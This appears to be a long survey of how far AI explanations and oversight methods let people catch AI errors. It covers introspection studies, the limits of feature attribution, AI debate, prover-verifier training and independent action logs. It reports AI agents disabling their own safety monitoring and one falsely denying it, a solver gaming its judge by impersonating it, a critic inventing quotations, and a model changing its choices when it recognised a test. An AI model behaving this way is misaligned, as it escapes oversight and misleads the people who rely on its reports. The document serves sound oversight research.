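Hint tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's 2025 study of addition examined a Claude model's internal computations and found that it had not added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method it described. A hint test would not have revealed this, because there was no outside influence for the model to leave out of its explanation.

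The example shows that a model can be wrong about its own workings, but not that it always is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a genuine self-report. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a Transformer because it was trained to say so meets the first condition but not the second. Third, the dependence must be internal, which rules out a model that infers its state from its own earlier output. Fourth, the model must register the state in some way before describing it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word, it may not have registered the state at all. Lindsey could test this last condition only indirectly.

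Lindsey puts a known "thought" into a model and asks the model about it. To make one for capital letters, he recorded the model's activations while it processed text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. In a new conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one, then added the difference to its activations. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

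When Lindsey injected a concept into the models' internal activations at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. Other models did worse. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected the concept and named it correctly. The model also described the thought as overly intense, but it may have made that up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests explanations of past actions more directly. He placed the word "bread" in the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the bread concept into the activations that preceded the word, the model said the word was intentional. The model had not chosen the word in either case. Its answer evidently draws on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. But the experiment shows that a model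 can sincerely claim an intention that somebody else put there.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how models detect injected concepts. The injected concept activates one set of internal features, which then suppress another set that normally makes the model answer "No". Detection improved substantially when the researchers removed the internal patterns associated with refusing requests, so models may be capable of more introspection than they normally show. The researchers acknowledge that genuine introspection is hard to distinguish from a simulation of it, and that even defining the difference is hard.

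A success rate of one in five under laboratory conditions is far too low for the bookkeeper. The task was also easier than explaining a decision, because a model can report that the concept of shouting is present without working out which of several considerations led it to propose a payment. Lindsey expects that introspection may improve as models do, and notes that a model that knows its own states better might also deceive people more effectively.

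### Explanation methods that rank the inputs

If a system's own account is unreliable, an overseer might prefer one from a separate method, such as the ranked lists that LIME produces. But some of these methods have failed tests too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and co-authors examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. They replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and produced the highlights again. Some methods gave nearly the same highlights as before, so their highlights can't reveal much about what the model learned, however sensible they look.

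*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit, which applies to any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores it gives to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up separate contributions from each input, each input gets the score it would have got alone. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties, and people often chose them over simpler methods for that reason.

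An invented example shows the problem. Two models score invoices by amount alone, and a higher score favours payment. The baseline is two past invoices, for $1,000 and $9,000, and the case to explain is the $4,800 invoice. Each model's scores run in straight lines between these three amounts.

| Model | Score at $1,000 | Score at $4,800 | Score at $9,000 | Average over baseline | Attribution at $4,800 |
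|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

With a single input, completeness fixes the attribution as 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for both models. Someone who sees "amount: +0.2" would naturally conclude that a larger invoice would score higher. This is true of model A but false of model B, even though both have the same attribution.

The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in one input, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution. The rule's sensitivity is how reliably it recognises the second kind of response, and its specificity is how reliably it recognises the first, each measured on the model for which the rule does worst. Then

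sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 on both measures, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof keeps the model fixed near the case in question and changes it elsewhere, where the baseline cases lie, until the attribution takes whatever value is needed.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary over a range and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the question is about. The possible models must include functions made of joined straight-line pieces, a condition that ordinary neural networks easily satisfy. The theorem also assumes that the user has no information about the model other than the attribution. If the user already knows that the model is a weighted sum, the attribution answers the question correctly.

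Because the theorem concerns the worst case, attributions might still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every case. Simpler methods, including LIME, often did better on the tabular data but were close to guessing on images.

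A plain gradient, which measures the model's response to a tiny change, reliably answers questions about changes that are small enough. For larger changes, a user can alter the input and run the model again. This is guaranteed to work with enough runs, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a small but real sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a blind search through a long email is hopeless. But a bookkeeper who already suspects the word "urgent" only has to test that word, and a handful of runs with and without it would be more informative than a ranked list.

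### A false denial in practice

The laboratory tests mostly examine the reasons AI systems give for their behaviour. An overseer also relies on a system's answers to simple questions about what it did, and these can be wrong too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which AI agents weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine programming work. One agent later falsely told its user that it had not weakened the monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

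OpenAI says that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had taken ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. It thinks the behaviour could be a harmless kind of over-persistence, but has no explanation it finds satisfactory. Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens. It is also unclear from the reports whether the denial was a deliberate lie or a mistake about the agent's own work, though the effect on the user was the same either way.

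A false statement about an action is easier to expose than a false reason. A log that the agent can't alter would show whether the monitoring was still in place, but no log will show directly whether the word "urgent" changed the agent's decision. An overseer with time for only one check should therefore compare the agent's account of its actions with an independent record. Researchers are also working on explanations that an overseer can verify without trusting the system, such as formal proofs.

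### What a faithful explanation would not guarantee

Even if all these problems were solved and the invoice agent reported exactly why it proposed each payment, its explanations might not reveal how it would act in other cases. For the roofing invoice, it might say it relied on the matching order and the supplier's history, and that the new account number counted slightly against payment. The bookkeeper would know why the agent acted as it did this time, but a differently worded invoice might trigger a habit that has never come up. Models A and B in the invented example gave the same score at $4,800 but would have given different scores at $5,000. An accurate explanation of one decision can omit such a difference.

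An explanation also does not constrain what an AI system does later. The software company may replace the underlying model, and even the same model may behave differently when the situation changes, for instance if it no longer seems to be under test. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored high enough to indicate that the model internally recognised a test and let this shape a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Even honest explanations collected during a test could therefore be poor evidence of what the model will do in ordinary use.

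A faithful explanation can still report bad reasons. An agent might truthfully report that it favours payment because completed payments earned it rewards in training. That would be extremely useful to a bookkeeper who understood it, but the agent would still have the wrong goal. The problem is harder when a bad goal happens to recommend the right action for now. Suppose an agent pays genuine invoices both because they are genuine and because paying them keeps the bookkeeper's trust. If it gives only the first reason, its explanation can be entirely true, but the bookkeeper will learn about the second only when the two reasons recommend different actions.

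## Explanations that can be checked without trusting the system

Suppose the invoice agent reports that it phoned the supplier and confirmed the new account. The bookkeeper has only the agent's word for this, and AI systems' statements about themselves are often unreliable. A phone bill that lists the call would be better evidence, because the agent didn't write it. An explanation becomes evidence when the overseer has a way to check it that would probably expose a false one, even if the system meant to mislead.

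Researchers have worked on four ways to make explanations checkable without trusting the system: formal proofs, debates between AI systems, training models to write solutions that others can check, and records that separate software keeps. None of them requires the explanation to reflect the system's actual reasoning. If a bookkeeper can confirm that an AI agent's case for paying an invoice is sound, it matters much less what led the agent to make it.

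### Formal proof

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Even a dishonest author would need a bug in the kernel or a contradiction in the axioms to get a false theorem accepted.

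In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, which they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These checks did not require anyone to trust Claude or Anthropic, or even to follow the argument.

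People still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms, though running several independent checkers makes an unnoticed bug much less likely. They also have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because the kernel can't check whether these mean what people think they mean. If the definitions had described a slightly different function from the one Riemann studied, Lean would have accepted a valid proof about that function instead.

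Mathematicians agree on a short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but it is easy to choose the wrong statement to prove about software. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output be in alphabetical order. An invoice agent could prove that every payment it makes matches an open order and still pay a fraudster who had copied the order number.

The building firm could sensibly ask for a proof that its payment software never releases more than $5,000 without the bookkeeper's approval. But there is no agreed formal statement of "this payment is safe". Whether a payment is safe depends partly on a judgement about acceptable risk and partly on who owns a bank account, a fact nobody can derive from axioms. The agent could assume that the supplier owns the account and prove the rest, but the bookkeeper's only doubt is whether that assumption is true.

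### How a debate between AI systems works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions that nobody can state formally. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the system that said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each system only for winning. Both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

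One system might recommend paying the invoice, and the other might object that the account number is new. The first replies that the supplier's email explains the change, and the second points out that nobody has called the number on file. The bookkeeper only needs to review that last point, not the whole case, because the first system would have answered it if it had a good answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose one system claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. It must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to a half with a wrong figure. The first system must then split that half in the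 same way. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range 1,024 times as large would need only ten more rounds, so a judge who could not count all the primes can still catch a false count.

In complexity theory, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation (polynomial time) can solve the problems in the class P without help. If one system provides evidence for the judge to check, the judge can solve those in NP. If two systems debate, the judge can solve those in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is far larger and that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. This theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

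In the original version of the theory, the honest system might need an exponential amount of computation to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) partly solved this problem with versions in which a polynomial amount is enough, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially more.

A more practical difficulty is that the opponent in an ordinary argument may not know where the error is, as it always does in the prime example. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one had no short rebuttal. They called these obfuscated arguments. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show where the argument fails, so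 the judge can't tell the flawed argument from a sound one.

In debate, the winning answer should be honest if lies are harder to defend than the truth and training finds near-perfect play. The overseer has to trust that both conditions hold, and trust the judge.

### Whether debates make judges more accurate

Irving and colleagues tested the idea without language. A program acting as judge had to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing them, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, so the judge could rely on the pixels being real.

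Later experiments in which the judge could check the evidence mostly went well. Khan and co-authors (2024) had language models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read, using quotations that the judge could verify. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Michael and colleagues had found a smaller advantage for debate when the debaters were human experts. Kenton and co-authors (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains probably came from the debaters finding the right passage for the judge rather than from better reasoning about it.

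The more important case for an overseer is when the AI knows more in general and the judge may start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims. With a debate, they were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models that imitated people with the same backgrounds and beliefs.

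Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Each judge chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and roughly half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

| What the judges had | Right before | Right after |
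|---|---|---|
| One AI system arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from the plain debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. A single advocate didn't help, which counts against relying on one agent's reasons, however well written. But 57.6% accuracy is not much better than chance, and the debate group started well below the single-advocate group, which makes its improvement look larger. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they were little more than a quarter of the total. A firm could perhaps act on confident verdicts and examine the others another way. Letting judges discuss the question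 after the debate added nothing.

Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that is almost certainly not due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this could be chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and a critic agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts correct and incorrect solutions equally. The gain came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

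In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had read the critic's opinion, instead summarising the disagreement as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a busy bookkeeper could easily check less too. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, which would make the method much cheaper to use.

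### Whether the more persuasive side wins

One objection to debate is that it rewards persuasion, and the side telling the truth may not be the more persuasive one. Khan and co-authors found some evidence against this, since judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But they selected for persuasiveness much less strongly than full training would.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes such training at Google DeepMind. A model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed model judged the solutions. In the baseline, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the votes that the solver lost. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

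In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because in most real tasks nobody has the right answers, so nobody would know when to stop training.

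However, the debate worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that, by default, debate training probably teaches systems to fool the judge. The limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. These results suggest that lies are harder to defend only when designers adapt the debate to each judge.

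Carro and colleagues had AI judges discuss a debate in panels of seven, with some judges instructed to start from true beliefs and others from false ones. When the judges were all copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. A company that relies on AI judges should therefore probably not use copies of a single model.

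### Training models to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train a model so that its solutions are easy to check, a property researchers call legibility. The need for such training seems to be growing. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models incomplete reasoning from 12 stronger ones and asked them to finish the task. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning, those from the best-performing models were among the least useful to the weaker models.

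*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines checkability by two conditions borrowed from the theory of proofs. Completeness means the system's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them. Soundness means the checker rejects every incorrect solution, including those an equally capable system wrote to fool it. With ordinary models, researchers can only approximate both conditions.

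One method trains two models on school mathematics problems with known answers. The small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model, the prover, is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. It is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, but these must actually be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The verifier's next round of training includes the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again. The best verifiers were much smaller than the prover. A verifier of the same size did not become harder to fool, and an extremely small one made training unstable.

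Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a model was trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those the model wrote before this training. With the prover–verifier method, people judged the helpful solutions about as well as they had at the start, and the model still became much better at mathematics. This worked partly because the small verifier was a reasonable substitute for a hurried person.

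The method improved accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report scores of 60% and 80%, respectively. Few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily, and on an important task, an overseer might reasonably prefer a system that is right more often.

Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They used small, old models, and they acknowledge that the older method might have done better if the model had been able to reason before writing its proof. They also did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions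 easier to check.

A rewritten solution is a post-hoc explanation, and it may reach the answer by a different route from the solver's. This is harmless in mathematics, where any valid derivation establishes the answer, but less so for the invoice, where a case for payment can be correct at every step and still leave out the new account number.

This training gives an overseer a better chance of spotting mistakes in the kind of task the model trained on, and of catching the tricks that came up during training. The overseer has to trust that people and the small verifier find the same things easy to check. People also seemed to get worse at finding errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on, which is a reason for caution, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also needs known answers, so nobody can yet apply it directly to questions such as whether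 an unusual payment is wise.

### Records the agent does not write

An independent record gives the least assurance that an action is right, since it shows only what happened. But the bookkeeper could use one now, without waiting for better theory or training.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen designed around such a record. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, which the user had said not to send.

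The review system never uses the agent's own description of its work. Separate software records every action with its actual inputs and effects, and tracks which files came from which. If a file draws on raw invoice rows, the software treats anything the agent makes from that file as drawing on them too. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action awaiting approval, and a sentence explaining what the action would do, given the earlier steps. The reviewer can open the recorded events that sentence is based on. The screen also shows any gaps in the record.

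Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others in a study of 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The table shows their counts as catch rates and false-stop rates, along with d′ calculated from those rates.

| Screen | Catch rate | False-stop rate | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
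| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

As the screens improved, people became better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones and somewhat readier to refuse. The share of actions they stopped rose from 27% to 45%, mostly because they caught more unsafe ones. The largest part of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The last two screens contain the same facts, and the difference between them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The new screen made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30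 such actions with each screen.

The reviewers in this study saw correct summaries. In a separate test, the software behind the screen flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 acceptable cases. When part of the record was missing, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. An overseer who uses such a screen therefore has to trust that the recorder captures everything the agent does and that nobody can tamper with it.

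Long tasks produce more records than anyone can read, so something has to choose what the overseer sees. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that groups the pieces of a programming agent's record into activities and links related ones. For this step it uses fixed rules, without a language model, and every piece keeps a reference to its source. A language model then reads the result and picks out decisions that the user should verify.

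They tested eight models in this role. In one test, the models read the record of a real programming session up to the point where the user objected, and had to find the decision that led to the objection. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 51% of sessions with the raw record and 56% with the organised one. All eight improved, but even the best missed the evidence in nearly two out of five sessions. In another test, where researchers had secretly changed what a program did, the average score for locating the changed code rose from 0.41 to 0.56.

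Sun and colleagues also tried the tool on five research tasks. In one, an agent's checks of its connection to an outside service had passed, but the record showed a stored response and no live request. With the tool, the agent told its user that the connection was still unverified.

The record in this system includes the agent's own messages, so a reader has to check whether a reference leads to an action or only to something the agent wrote. The overseer also depends on a model to select the decisions, and if it selects the wrong ones, the references will be accurate but the overseer won't see the decisions that mattered. Summaries carry a similar risk, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing reviewers deliberately wrong summaries to see whether they open the underlying events and notice the errors.

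## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

Hossain and colleagues tested an approval screen that gave people better facts about what an agent had done, and people who used it caught more of the agent's unsafe actions. It is less clear that showing people an AI system's reasons has the same effect. Researchers have studied this for years, mostly with systems that give advice and more recently with agents, and their results are mixed.

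### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, people make a series of small decisions, such as whether a product review is positive or negative. An AI system recommends an answer each time, and the participant makes the final choice. Researchers randomly assign participants to see the recommendation alone or with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and arrange for the AI to be wrong in a fixed share of cases, often around one in five.

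Participants can accept wrong advice, which is overreliance, or reject correct advice, which is underreliance. Researchers measure overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, so it equals one minus the catch rate. The share of correct recommendations that people reject is the false-stop rate. This design can measure both rates, but only if the researchers report decisions about right and wrong advice separately. Many report only overall accuracy, which for yes-or-no questions is

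accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p·h

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the catch rate and f the false-stop rate. Suppose the AI is wrong in 16% of cases, and an explanation lowers the catch rate from 60% to 50% and the false-stop rate from 10% to 8%. Accuracy barely moves, from 85.2% to 85.3%, although another tenth of the errors now get through.

### Explanations that make people agree

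Early experiments often found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI was usually much better at the task than they were. In one study on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would have raised their accuracy, and using the AI's answers without human involvement would have been more accurate still.

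In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews, or answer questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. On each task, one group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported an answer, chosen by LIME or by a human expert. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument.

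People shown the AI's recommendation and confidence figure were right on 89% of the beer reviews, compared with 82% for people alone. With the words behind the AI's answer highlighted, accuracy was 88%, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. But when Bansal and colleagues separated the cases by whether the AI was right, they found that explanations tended to make people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice either way. In signal detection terms, the explanations mostly changed how readily people objected and did little to help them tell good advice from bad.

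The book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes themselves. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, which may have led them to trust the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that gave reasons for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. For the reviews, the AI was right in 18 of the 25 low-confidence cases, so general suspicion could easily cause more errors than it prevented. Similarly, a bookkeeper who refused every invoice that the agent called uncertain could refuse more valid invoices than invalid ones.

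### When checking is cheap

Working out whether highlighted words justify a verdict on a beer review takes about as much effort as reading the review. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think this is why so many experiments found no benefit. Others had blamed overreliance on fixed habits of mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat it as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain. In a simple version of this account, a person checks when

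q·B > C

where q is the chance that the check will reveal an error, B is what catching the error is worth to that person, and C is the effort of checking. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes C small enough.

One study used mazes, whose difficulty is easy to vary. Participants had to identify the true exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's suggestion, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would discover the mistake.

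The first experiment had 340 participants. Without explanations, overreliance was higher on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10), as the account predicts. The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the hard mazes (50 by 50) but made no difference on the easy ones, which people could solve at a glance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the medium mazes too, but it did not.

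Five experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, varied the difficulty of the maze, the type of explanation and the reward. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a summary by the university's AI institute, reports that written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. Following them was as much work as solving the maze. Overreliance fell further when the highlighted route made the AI's mistake more obvious, for instance by changing colour where it crossed a wall. It also fell when people could earn a bonus for correct answers. In another experiment, people could give up some pay in exchange for the AI's help. They valued that help more on harder mazes, and valued the highlighted route more than the written directions.

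Overreliance measures only how often people accept the AI's wrong answers, so they could reduce it by rejecting every answer. That probably did not happen here, because overall accuracy also rose on the hard mazes. Any increase in correct answers rejected was smaller than the increase in errors caught.

In the experiments, a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong explanation, but few real systems can guarantee this. An easy check is useful only if it would fail when the advice is wrong. For the invoice, the useful check is phoning the supplier rather than checking the order number, so the agent would help most by showing the supplier's phone number from the firm's own records.

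### Results across many experiments

Researchers compare experiments that measure performance in different ways by converting the results to a common scale, such as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual results typically vary), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

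*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Neither giving an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team used the same set-up for several tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better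 at knowing when to overrule the AI. These results are discouraging for oversight of systems that are more capable than their overseers.

However, the analysis pools measures of overall performance, so it cannot show how explanations affect catches and false stops. The effect Bansal and colleagues found would appear as no effect in the pooled figures. These figures also give every mistake the same weight, although an overseer might accept slightly lower average accuracy in exchange for fewer disasters. The experiments also predate most current AI agents.

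Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and explanations still didn't improve overall accuracy.

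Quick feedback alone could also teach the bookkeeper to refuse too few invoices. If the bookkeeper refuses a genuine invoice, the supplier will probably complain within days, but if a fraudulent one gets through, nobody may notice until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later.

### What people read and what they already know

Participants in these experiments may not read the explanations at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. In some explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the plainly wrong answer, and 87% of the people who received this test missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than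 five seconds on the explanation.

The test was hard to pass because it came with the easiest case in the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read on. They generally spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. They were not careless overall, since accuracy rose from 65.5% on first choices to 72.3% on final ones, close to the AI's 73%. Those who took longer were no more accurate. Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees is a reasonable way to save effort, but an overseer who does so can miss mistakes that look right to both them and the AI, such as accepting a well-forged invoice.

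An explanation can also fail because it gives people no new information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who has the AI's full input and draws every correct conclusion from it. An explanation computed from the AI's input and output cannot help this person, because it adds nothing they don't already know. If such explanations help real people, it must be because people miss things in the input.

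Guo and colleagues therefore ask how much room for improvement a task leaves. They first estimate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the case's details than without them. Then they estimate how much of that gain people already achieve unaided. The remainder is the most an explanation could add, and researchers can compare it with the change they observe.

They applied this to the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Most of the explanations added almost nothing useful to what people's own judgements already reflected, and their measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. Researchers could have predicted this from a trial run without explanations. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people did poorly on their own, highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar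 reviews raised it by 8.

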